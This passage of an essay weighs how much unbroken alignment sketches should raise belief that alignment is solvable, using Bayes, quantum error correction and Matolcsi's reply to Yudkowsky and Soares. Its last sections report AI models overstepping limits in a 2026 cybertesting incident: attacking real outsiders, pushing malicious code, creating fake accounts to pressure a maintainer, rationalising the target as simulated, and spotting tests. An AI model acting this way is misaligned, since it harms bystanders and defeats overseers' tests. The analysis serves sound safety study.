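Two persistent critics thought real machines would never satisfy such assumptions. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov complained that the assumptions were idealisations, and that nobody had worked out how closely a machine had to match them. He added that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 10^300 numbers, which he thought no one could ever control. That argument is weak, because describing the joint probabilities of 1,000 coins takes just as many numbers, and nobody has to control each one to toss the coins. The mathematician Gil Kalai conjectured that in the states that error correction needs, errors would tend to strike many qubits together.

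Meanwhile, theorists were designing schemes that could tolerate higher error rates. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* reports that when qubits could interact only with their neighbours, older schemes had thresholds of around 0.001% or lower. A scheme called the surface code raised this to about 0.75%. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) found values between about 0.5% and 1.1%, depending on the assumed noise.

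*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a long-awaited test of the theory. The team stored one protected qubit in groups of qubits of increasing size, and each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest group had 101 qubits and an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. If the same factor held, ten more steps would bring the rate below one in a million, but would require nearly 1,500 qubits for each protected one. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites a second experiment below the threshold, by a group including the physicist Jian-Wei Pan.

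Above the threshold, larger groups would have done worse, so the result is strong evidence against the view that real noise would never allow error correction to help. The critics were partly right about correlated errors, though. In a further test with a simpler code, Google's researchers found that bursts of these errors struck about once an hour and limited how reliable the system could become. An hour is about 3 billion cycles, which is ample for a demonstration but too short for some of the calculations people want to run.

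Google's device also only stored a qubit and didn't compute with it. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, estimated that breaking a standard encryption key would take a little under a million qubits, each somewhat better than those in Google's device. As of December 2026, nobody has built a machine close to that size.

### Comparing the cases

| Paper design | What its supporters assumed | What tested it | How it ended |
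|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket to orbit | Engineers would learn to build light tanks and powerful engines | Launches | Success in 1957 |
| Molecular manufacturing | Motion can direct single reactions, and vast numbers of machines can do this reliably | Experiments on single reactions | The first assumption holds for a few reactions; the second is untested |
| First-of-a-kind chemical plants | The estimate covers everything the plant will need | Construction and the first year of operation | Average cost about twice the earliest estimates; half the plants well below planned output |
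| First hydrogen bomb concept | The simplified calculations left out nothing important | Better calculations | It failed, and a different concept worked |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer | Errors are rare and mostly independent | Google's 2024 experiment | True enough for one stored qubit; no large machine yet |

In most of these cases the engineers could try again. Cowie and colleagues could repeat a step 197 times, and the Navy could replace a bad reactor in a submarine. Even when a chemical plant failed, its owners lost only money. Paper designs look much better in a field that allows second attempts, which the builders of a superintelligence may not get.

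These cases are also famous, and people remember paper designs that led to something. The RAND study comes closest to a proper sample, but it covers only completed plants. In the cryptography competition, by contrast, it was possible to follow every entry, and about half failed. A different list of cases could easily be less encouraging. Between 1946 and 1961, for example, the United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber. Engineers ran jet engines on a reactor's heat on the ground, so the idea wasn't physically impossible, but President Kennedy cancelled the project before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

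## How much should a sketch change a probability?

Leonardo's drawing was weak evidence for flight because people can draw machines that could never fly. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on that weakness. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

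odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which there are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the odds that a given patient is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore moves the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The patient is still probably healthy, because so many patients were healthy to begin with.

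### An unbroken sketch

Now suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that alignment is solvable at level 2, meaning that some method would work given unlimited resources. The evidence is that a sketch exists and nobody has broken it. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

If only a few people have glanced at the sketch, they probably won't have found a fatal flaw, whether or not alignment is solvable. Suppose the chance that they find none is 90% if alignment is solvable and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or 1.125, which raises a reader's probability that alignment is solvable from 50% to 53%.

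If specialists have spent years attacking the sketch, the chances might be 50% and 5%. The ratio is then 10, which raises a belief of 50% to 91%.

A sketch is less likely to survive serious attack, even if alignment is solvable, but its survival is then much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the chance of survival if alignment is solvable and the chance if it is not. The figure to worry about is the 5% chance that a sketch would survive even though alignment is unsolvable. If that chance were really 20%, the probability that alignment is solvable would rise to only 71%.

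The 50% may also be too high, because a solvable problem can still attract bad sketches, as flight did. One way to get 50% is to assume that, if alignment is solvable, half of all sketches are sound, and that serious critics pass 95% of sound sketches and 5% of flawed ones. Half is generous, and if the share is only one in 20, a sketch's chance of surviving criticism drops to 9.5% and the likelihood ratio to 1.9. The reader's probability that alignment is solvable then ends up at 66% instead of 91%, and the probability that this particular sketch is sound is 33% instead of 86%.

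People can easily confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of the claim. In 2021, for example, Christiano put his chance of finding a proposal with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, which is a probability of the evidence.

### A broken sketch

If a surviving sketch raises belief, a broken one has to lower it. The same illustrative figures give the following results:

| Result | Chance if solvable | Chance if not | Belief, starting from 50% |
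|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a casual look | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Fails a casual look | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Survives serious attack | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Fails under serious attack | 50% | 95% | 34% |

The expected gains and losses in probability have to balance. A casual look at a sketch has an 85% chance of adding about 3 percentage points to the probability that alignment is solvable and a 15% chance of subtracting about 17, which averages out to no change. Someone who would ignore a failure therefore can't consistently be reassured by a success. Ignoring a failure is nearly right if only one sketch in 20 is sound even when alignment is solvable, since the failure then lowers the probability from 50% to just 49%.

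On the figures in the table, five independent failures under serious attack would reduce belief that alignment is solvable from 50% to about 4%. Suppose instead that, if alignment is solvable, there is a 40% chance that researchers all share a mistaken assumption that ruins every sketch they write, and that otherwise each sketch has a one-in-six chance of failing. A single sketch would still fail half the time if alignment is solvable, so the first failure lowers belief to 34%, as before. After five failures, belief is still 34%. The last four failures are almost no evidence about whether alignment is solvable, but they are good evidence that, if it is, researchers need a different starting point.

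None of the 197 entries in ARC's contest solved its problem. How much this should lower the probability that a solution exists depends mainly on how many separate ideas the entries contained. Someone might have started at 50% and expected one attempt in 20 to be sound if a solution existed. That person should now put the probability at about one in 24,000 if all the entries were independent, but at about 37% if they amounted to ten separate ideas.

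### From solvable to solved

Even if there is a 91% chance that a method is possible, the chance that one gets used may be much lower. Suppose a possible method has a 50% chance of being affordable, an affordable one has a 40% chance of being ready in time, and one that is ready has a 50% chance of being used. The overall chance that a method gets used is then about 9%.

| Claim | Before the sketch | After a casual look | After serious attack |
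|---|---|---|---|
| A method is possible with unlimited resources | 50% | 53% | 91% |
| It is also affordable | 25% | 26% | 45% |
| It is also ready in time | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| People also use it | 5% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Serious scrutiny nearly doubles the chance in every row, raising it by 41 percentage points in the top row but only 4 in the bottom row.

This assumes that the sketch has no bearing on the later steps. If it were detailed enough to raise the chance that the method is affordable from 50% to 80%, the last figure would rise to about 15%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A cheap method is probably also quicker to develop, so estimating each probability separately and multiplying them will tend to give too low an answer.

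A sketch adds least for somebody who already thought a solution possible. Suppose a pessimist like Yudkowsky starts at 98% on the first row, the probability that a solution is possible. If the sketch survives serious scrutiny, that rises to 99.8%, and his last figure moves from 9.8% to just under 10%. Even an airtight proof of possibility could add only 0.2 points to that last figure. Yudkowsky's doubts in *AGI Ruin* concern the later rows, where new evidence could change his mind a great deal.

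Someone who starts at 1% on the first row ends at 9% after the same scrutiny, which is a large change but still leaves them thinking that alignment is probably impossible. The sketch is most reassuring to people who were undecided about whether alignment is possible, and they may not be the people its author is arguing with.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some sketches come with an argument that seems to settle the question. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader shouldn't simply adopt the conclusion of such an argument. They were concerned with scientific reports that put a tiny probability on some catastrophe. A report can give only the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*, whereas the public wants to know the probability of catastrophe. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the two are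 related by

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A). A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

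A flaw in the argument behind a middling risk estimate could just as easily make the estimate too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so allowing for a flaw tends to raise it. For the same reason, allowing for a flaw tends to lower estimates close to 100%. This applies both to claims that a sketch makes alignment certainly solvable and to claims that a theorem makes it certainly impossible. If there is a 20% chance that an impossibility proof doesn't apply to real AI systems, and a 50% chance that alignment is solvable in that case, the overall chance that alignment is solvable is 10% rather than zero.

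The formula gives the same answer as Bayes' rule when applied to a sketch. In the less generous case above, the surviving sketch has a 33% chance of being sound. If it is sound, alignment is certain to be solvable. If it is flawed, alignment has a 49% chance of being solvable some other way. The overall probability that alignment is solvable is therefore 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.49, or 66%.

Where do the flaws come from? Ord and colleagues separate an argument's background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. If the calculations are independent of the rest, the chance that everything is in order is

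P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations).

Multiplying illustrative values of 80%, 70% and 90% gives about 50%. Checking the calculations in Lean would raise the 90% to at most 100%, and the product to at most 56%.

Models can fail even when good experts build them and the stakes are obvious. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their calculations omitted a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

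Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One influential analysis put the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

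A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being flawed have only a 1% chance of both being flawed. But if both depend on the same doubtful premise, the chance could still be close to 10%. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for including backup arguments. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that argument failed too, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

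The correction applies to their own paper, as they point out. Someone who thinks the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong should still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

### Failing to find a flaw

People who defend a sketch often say that nobody has found a flaw in it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) analyses a similar argument from physics. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they can't yet test because years of searching haven't produced another that fits what they know. From the 1980s, for example, they were confident that something like the Higgs mechanism gives particles their mass, long before a collider found a Higgs particle in 2012. They had no particular confidence in any one version of the mechanism.

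Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search can be evidence for a theory if five conditions hold. They call a theory "correct" if it fits all past and future observations.

1. Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is correct.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard they are to find, which includes how clever the searchers are and what tools they have.
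3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is correct.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller number makes both a failed search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

Under these conditions, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is correct. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

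The analogous argument for sketches replaces "the theory is correct" with "the sketch works", and "alternatives" with "fatal flaws". Conditions 1 and 4 are then true almost by definition, since a sketch works only if it has no fatal flaws. Condition 3 is hard to dispute. Condition 5 requires some chance that the sketch has no fatal flaws, and some chance that critics would find one if it did have any. Condition 2 is the doubtful one, because a long or vague sketch is likely to have more flaws and also to be harder to check. The argument may still hold, since *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem that doesn't need condition 2.

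The theorem guarantees that belief goes up, but the increase may be small. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people searching, and that it may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose a sketch has a 20% chance of being sound, and there is a 50% chance that its critics are good enough for the job. If the sketch has a fatal flaw, critics who are good enough find it 90% of the time, and critics who aren't find it 10% of the time. If the critics report finding nothing, the chance that the sketch is sound rises to 33%, but there is a 60% chance that it has a fatal flaw and the critics weren't good enough, which is hard to dismiss when the method is meant to control something cleverer than they are.

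The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that a failed search for alternatives to a theory is significant evidence for the theory only if one starts with implausible probabilities for how many alternatives exist. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that these probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. If similar theories from the same field have repeatedly passed their tests, it is reasonable to think that the field's theories have few rivals.

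That reply is less useful for alignment. Cryptographers can at least look up how designs like theirs have fared, but no comparable record exists for methods of aligning a superintelligence. In their original paper, Dawid and colleagues see the same difficulty for philosophical theories, which have no history of empirical tests to help judge how much a failed search should count.

### Can a toy model refute an impossibility claim?

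A sketch might also change a probability by undermining a particular reason for thinking that alignment is impossible. Philosophers of science have argued over whether very simple models can do this. Their standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of households live on a checkerboard. Each household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be happy as a local minority, the board often ends up sharply divided. No real city works like this, but someone who thought segregation could arise only from strong prejudice may become less sure after seeing the model.

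In 2009 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that this is real learning. He was defending what he called *minimal models*, which don't resemble the world, aren't bound by its laws and don't isolate any real cause. He thought that a credible minimal model describes a relevant possibility, and that considering it can justify changing our confidence that something is necessary or impossible.

Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, replies that supporters of this view never explain which features of a minimal model let people learn from it. He sees no reason why a model should change anyone's mind about real cities unless it has some connection with them. But a model with that connection isn't minimal in the strict sense, so the thesis becomes trivial. His shorter article, *No Learning from Minimal Models*, concludes that people can learn about the world from such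 a model only when they add information or assumptions about the real thing.

Some defenders of minimal models now distinguish *epistemic* possibility (something is possible for all anyone knows) from *objective* possibility (it really could happen). They say this distinction shows how minimal models can support claims of objective possibility. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli denies that minimal models can do so by themselves, though he allows that highly idealised models may still be useful.

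In alignment, how much a sketch should change a probability depends largely on how general the impossibility claim is. Suppose a critic says that a weak judge can never get reliable answers from much stronger players, whatever the arrangement. The chess version of debate refutes this, even though it doesn't resemble a real AI system, because the claim also covers perfect chess players. Now suppose the critic says that people can't get reliable answers from the neural networks that companies will actually train. Chess with perfect players doesn't refute that. It could remove one reason for believing it, if the critic had relied on the general claim, but going further would require showing that trained networks behave enough like perfect players. Fumagalli has the stronger argument about this narrower kind of claim, which is the kind that matters to a company deciding whether to build something.

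### Who looked, and who heard about it

The calculations so far assume that the reader knows how hard people tried to break the sketch. Often nobody knows. A sketch in an obscure blog post, for example, may have no known flaws because nobody has looked for them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that specialists attacked the sketch seriously and a 70% chance that it got only a casual look. On the original figures, its chance of survival is 78% if alignment is solvable and 57.5% if it isn't, so learning that nobody has broken it raises the probability that alignment is solvable from 50% to only 58%.

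Retractions show how much the apparent error rate depends on scrutiny. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is presumably higher still.

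Who does the looking also matters, because people who build a model hoping for a particular answer tend to get it, whether that answer is that something is safe or that it is dangerous. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a separate team tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two repeatedly criticize each other's work.

Evidence can also be missing because the event it would record leaves no observers. Experts judged the Brookhaven collider safe partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would see a surviving Earth even in a universe where such disasters were common, because nobody is left to observe a destroyed planet. Allowing for this, they estimated the risk at less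 than one in a trillion per year. The experts had been right that the collider was safe, but none of them had noticed that part of their reasoning was faulty.

Finally, readers may hear only about the sketches that survive. Suppose researchers write 50 sketches, and each has a 5% chance of surviving serious attack even if alignment is unsolvable. There is then a 92% chance that at least one survives. A reader who sees only a survivor should raise the probability that alignment is solvable from 50% to about 52%, roughly what a casual look would justify, even though every sketch faced a serious attack. If the reader also knew about the 49 failures, the survivor might well count against a solution. On the generous assumption that half of all sketches are sound, about 25 should have survived.

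Failed ideas can easily go unreported. An author may drop an idea after a colleague points out a fatal flaw, and a company may test a method privately and report only the version that worked. Reported failures can also mislead, because a critic may declare a sketch broken after finding a hypothetical failure that no real network would produce. ARC avoided much of this trouble by publishing its counterexamples with the contest results. Readers could see roughly how many different ideas had failed and judge for themselves whether a particular counterexample was realistic.

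## Can a plan on paper refute the forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone?

A plan doesn't have to be very good to refute an extreme forecast. The best-known such forecast about AI is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Their central claim is that if any company or group, anywhere in the world, builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", with an understanding of AI even roughly like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

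The claim is conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, as the authors hope. They don't state a probability for the claim, but David Matolcsi (2025), in *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, reads the book as implying more than 90%. (IABIED is short for the book's title. Matolcsi works at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.) *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, says the authors literally believe the book's title.

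### Why the authors reject existing plans

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI systems. Developers use an automated process to adjust a modern model until its outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they have little insight into why it produces those outputs. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI told Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk tried changing the instructions, then complained that the problem lay deeper in the model.

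Training also rewards a model for how it behaves, whatever drives produce the behaviour. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that a language model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one, and argues that a model that acts friendly needn't be kind underneath either.

They divide the future into *Before*, when AI systems can't yet take over the world, and *After*, when they can. Developers can test a method only Before, but it has to work After, on the first attempt.

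Leike aims to build a trustworthy AI system that can do alignment research for us. According to Matolcsi, MIRI often argues that an AI will either be too confused about philosophy to do this work, or so good at reasoning about goals that it examines its own and stops being safe. Matolcsi finds this argument dubious, and Leike's plan can only work if it is wrong. But Leike has agreed with part of the pessimists' case. In a 2023 announcement quoted in MIRI's memo, he and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and "will not scale to superintelligence".

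### A billion decent minds

Matolcsi's counterexample has eight steps.

1. Some of his friends are clever and cooperative enough that billions of copies of their minds, running on computers at 100 times human speed, would soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war.
2. Some of the same friends are decent enough that their copies would probably not kill everyone.
3. With techniques similar to current ones, developers will probably be able to build AIs about as clever, cooperative and benevolent as these friends, at least for a few years at a time and under normal conditions.
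4. Billions of copies of such an AI, running at 100 times human speed, would also soon surpass humanity.
5. This collective would be a superintelligence in the usual sense, which is also the book's.
6. The collective would probably not kill everyone.
7. Copying an AI and speeding it up counts as using techniques similar to current ones.
8. It is therefore possible to build a superintelligence with such techniques without its being overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

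Matolcsi uses the copied friends as a comparison, to make it plausible that a huge, fast population of decent minds could stay decent. A billion copies at that speed would do 100 billion years of thinking in a year, about 12 times as much as everyone now alive. Matolcsi doesn't suggest trying to copy human minds, which nobody can do today.

As added precautions, he would limit each copy to 20 years of its own time, keep most copies under a year old, and have new copies watch the older ones. At 100 times human speed, a copy would reach the 20-year limit in 73 calendar days, and most copies would be less than four calendar days old.

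For step 3, he imagines developers giving an AI months-long tasks, catching it when it goes wrong, and retraining it. He thinks they could safely study a single copy running at normal speed because it would be no more dangerous than one of his friends, who couldn't take over the world alone. He also thinks a human-level AI would find it hard to hide a plot throughout its training.

### How good does the plan have to be?

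If every way of building a superintelligence has at least a 90% chance of killing everyone, no plan can have more than a 10% chance of working. One plan with an 18% chance of working would refute the 90% claim.

The plan's chance of success depends on steps 3 to 7. Suppose a reader gives steps 3 and 6 a 50% chance each and the other three 90% each, given that the earlier steps hold. The plan then has an 18% chance of working. If the reader lowers step 3 to 30% and step 6 to 40%, the plan's chance falls to just under 9%, which is too low to refute the forecast. The plan also fails to refute it if any single step has less than a 10% chance, however likely the rest are.

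Long chains fall towards the line quickly:

| Number of uncertain steps | Each step 90% likely | Each step 80% likely | Each step 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 12% |
| 8 | 43% | 17% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 3% |

So Matolcsi can be right that each step is fairly likely, and the whole plan can still have close to a 10% chance of working. But his argument requires a much lower probability for each step than an argument that the plan would probably work.

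A more basic difficulty is that even if a plan has an 18% chance of working when tried, developers may be unlikely to try it. Suppose they would choose Matolcsi's plan one time in five, and every other approach would certainly kill everyone. The overall chance of survival is then 0.2 × 18%, or 3.6%, so a forecast of a 96% chance that everyone dies is about right.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post made this objection with an analogy. If someone warns that a major nuclear power launching most of its weapons would kill more than a billion people, it is pedantic to reply that the country could fire them all into the ocean. The warning is about what would happen if countries used the weapons as people expect. On that reading, a safe but unlikely way of building a superintelligence is just as irrelevant to the forecast that superintelligence would kill everyone.

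The objection is fair, although Yudkowsky and Soares invited the literal reading by writing "anything remotely like". Another commenter had taken "current techniques" to include the AI companies' actual plans. He said the post changed his view of the title from literally true to basically reasonable, though perhaps not literally true on some readings.

Matolcsi accepts that his counterexample is "kind of irrelevant in practice", because companies would probably go on to build faster and more unified minds instead of waiting for the collective to finish its work. He wanted to find out whether the authors think that nobody could build a safe superintelligence with present knowledge, or that nobody could do it while keeping up with reckless rivals. The difference would matter a great deal to a careful group with no rivals. One commenter put the chance that everyone dies at about 75% if a random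 company builds a superintelligence under intense time pressure, but 25% if a cautious international project does it.

### Byrnes's three obstacles

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the book makes three separate arguments:

- no alignment plan works even on paper;
- if there were such a plan, careful people would still fail to carry it out on the first critical try;
- people won't be careful, because they will be racing one another.

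He compares the second to a new rocket engine. The design may be sound and every component may have passed its tests, but the first full-scale engine will still almost certainly blow up.

Any one of the three obstacles would be enough for disaster, so survival requires getting past them all. If the chances of doing so are 50%, 50% and 30%, the overall chance of survival is 7.5% and the forecast of disaster is 92.5%, even though no single obstacle is more than 70% likely to be fatal. A perfect plan on paper would remove the first obstacle, but the forecast would fall only to 85%. Multiplication lowers both the chance that Matolcsi's chain of steps succeeds and the chance of surviving several obstacles in a row.

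Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would object most strongly to step 3. His own objection is that he doesn't expect language models to lead to general human-level AI, and he thinks the approach that does will make step 3 even less likely.

Matolcsi answered that he had never claimed his plan works on paper. He doesn't know whether a stable collective is possible even in principle, and he thinks trying to build one would be "deeply irresponsible". He claims only that nobody should be more than 90% sure it would fail on Byrnes's first two counts, and he grants it does nothing about the third. Because he isn't sure a stable collective is possible, his plan is weak as an existence proof, but it is still a reasonable argument against a forecast that leaves so little room for doubt.

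### Would the copies stay decent?

One commenter referred Matolcsi to the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", which argues against step 3. He replied that the book is about superhuman AI, whereas step 3 concerns AI of roughly human ability. He would find it a new and surprising disagreement if the authors think developers can't make even a human-level AI basically nice.

Other critics attacked step 6. The commenter J Bostock thought the collective would go "horrendously", and pointed to experiments in which language models talk to each other for a very long time. The conversations soon drift far from anything in the models' training and become deranged, often ending in talk of spirals, candles and the void. Matolcsi suggested adding fresh copies that read only the last few messages and can replace any copy that has drifted. Another critic replied that some text might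 reliably take over fresh copies too, so the replacements would only change which text became dominant.

The collective could also go wrong without any madness. Copies that want to multiply will outnumber those that don't, and over time the population may come to have goals that none of the originals had. Outsiders could stir up quarrels between factions. Restarting the whole collective often enough might prevent this, but a collective that keeps restarting would probably lose to a rival that doesn't. A model might also learn to be kind when one copy runs at normal speed but to seize power when it is part of a vast, fast collective, and tests on single copies would never reveal this.

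The precautions work best if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten observers misses a dangerous action 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million cases. If there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in 20. Copies of a single model seem quite likely to share a blind spot. Matolcsi would give the copies slightly different filters, but it is hard to know how much difference is enough.

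The commenter plex doubted even step 2, because an enormous population of copied people would live in conditions no human mind has ever faced, and strange ideas could spread among them very fast. Matolcsi was confident that an army of copies of himself wouldn't kill everyone, but nobody can check whether he is right.

### People who care about others

Step 2 appeals to a natural example, people who care for others, which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope cited in 2022 as evidence about alignment. Ordinary genes and an ordinary upbringing very often produce a person who loves her brother and goes on caring when nobody is watching, though nobody programmed her to. Such people show that intelligence doesn't in itself rule out kindness, just as birds showed that flight was possible.

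Yudkowsky and Soares also use humans as an example, but of failure, because birth control defeats what evolution selected people for. Some of their critics reply that most people still want children. According to Matolcsi, MIRI answers that with better technology people will replace their children's genes with designed ones, or give up biological children altogether. He thinks humanity might instead ban gene editing and fill much of the universe with unedited people. All of them could be right about the facts and still disagree about what counts as success. People often care about each other, which is encouraging if the question is whether a mind can be kind. But developers want an AI to care about the things they choose, and evolution's record of making people care about what it selected for is mixed at best.

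Kind people also become kind among rough equals, who can answer back. Even someone who would never lie to a friend may give no thought to bedbugs, and a superintelligence might see people as more like bedbugs than friends. Power has often corrupted people, and no one has ever had as much of it as a billion fast copies of an AI would have. Unlike the bird, which showed people all of flight, a kind person demonstrates only part of what an aligned superintelligence would have to do.

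### Well-behaved models

Today's models are closer to what developers would actually build. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that getting AIs to do what their users intend is "basically happening". The old worry was that training an AI hard on an imperfect measure would make it value things people don't. Models have become much cleverer as developers have trained them harder and harder, but the essay describes them as "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest 12-year-old. This is a fair point against anyone who expected hostile behaviour by now.

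Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because their theory predicts it too. Developers train models to behave well in ordinary conversation, so a model with strange drives would also do so. To distinguish a friendly model from one with strange drives, they look at unusual situations, where they find blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots that feed users' delusions. A chatbot asked in the abstract whether it is wrong to encourage someone's psychosis will say yes. They conclude that an AI can know what friendliness requires and not act on it.

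Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book isn't filled with evidence for the claim in its title. They are right to be wary of a theory that treats an AI's good behaviour as superficial and its bad behaviour as confirmation. But the supplement suggests where to look for evidence, and a test in 2026 provided unusually detailed evidence.

### The July 2026 test

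The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could break into computers. It had left internet access on and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

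In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, even after 16 edits. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

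This closely matches what Yudkowsky and Soares had described, a model that can state the right answer and then does something else. But the motive was less sinister than the ones in their forecast. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, and they found it giving bad reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason they found favoured carrying on.

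They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, which could mean that Anthropic's alignment training has improved. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of attempts. A model would score zero whether it had learned to behave well or did so because it had spotted the test, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of attempts it stated that its tools were returning fake results.

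The best evidence on the other side comes from a much larger search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the UK test, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, most from other kinds of work, and found no other case as serious.

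Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 in the UK test. Most of the transcripts gave the model little reason or opportunity to break into anything, whereas the UK test gave it a hard task, a live connection and no safeguards. The low rate in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence about the rate in a collective of billions. Even if the rate were one in 120 million, a billion copies with one transcript each would produce about eight break-ins, which would not be catastrophic if other copies noticed them.

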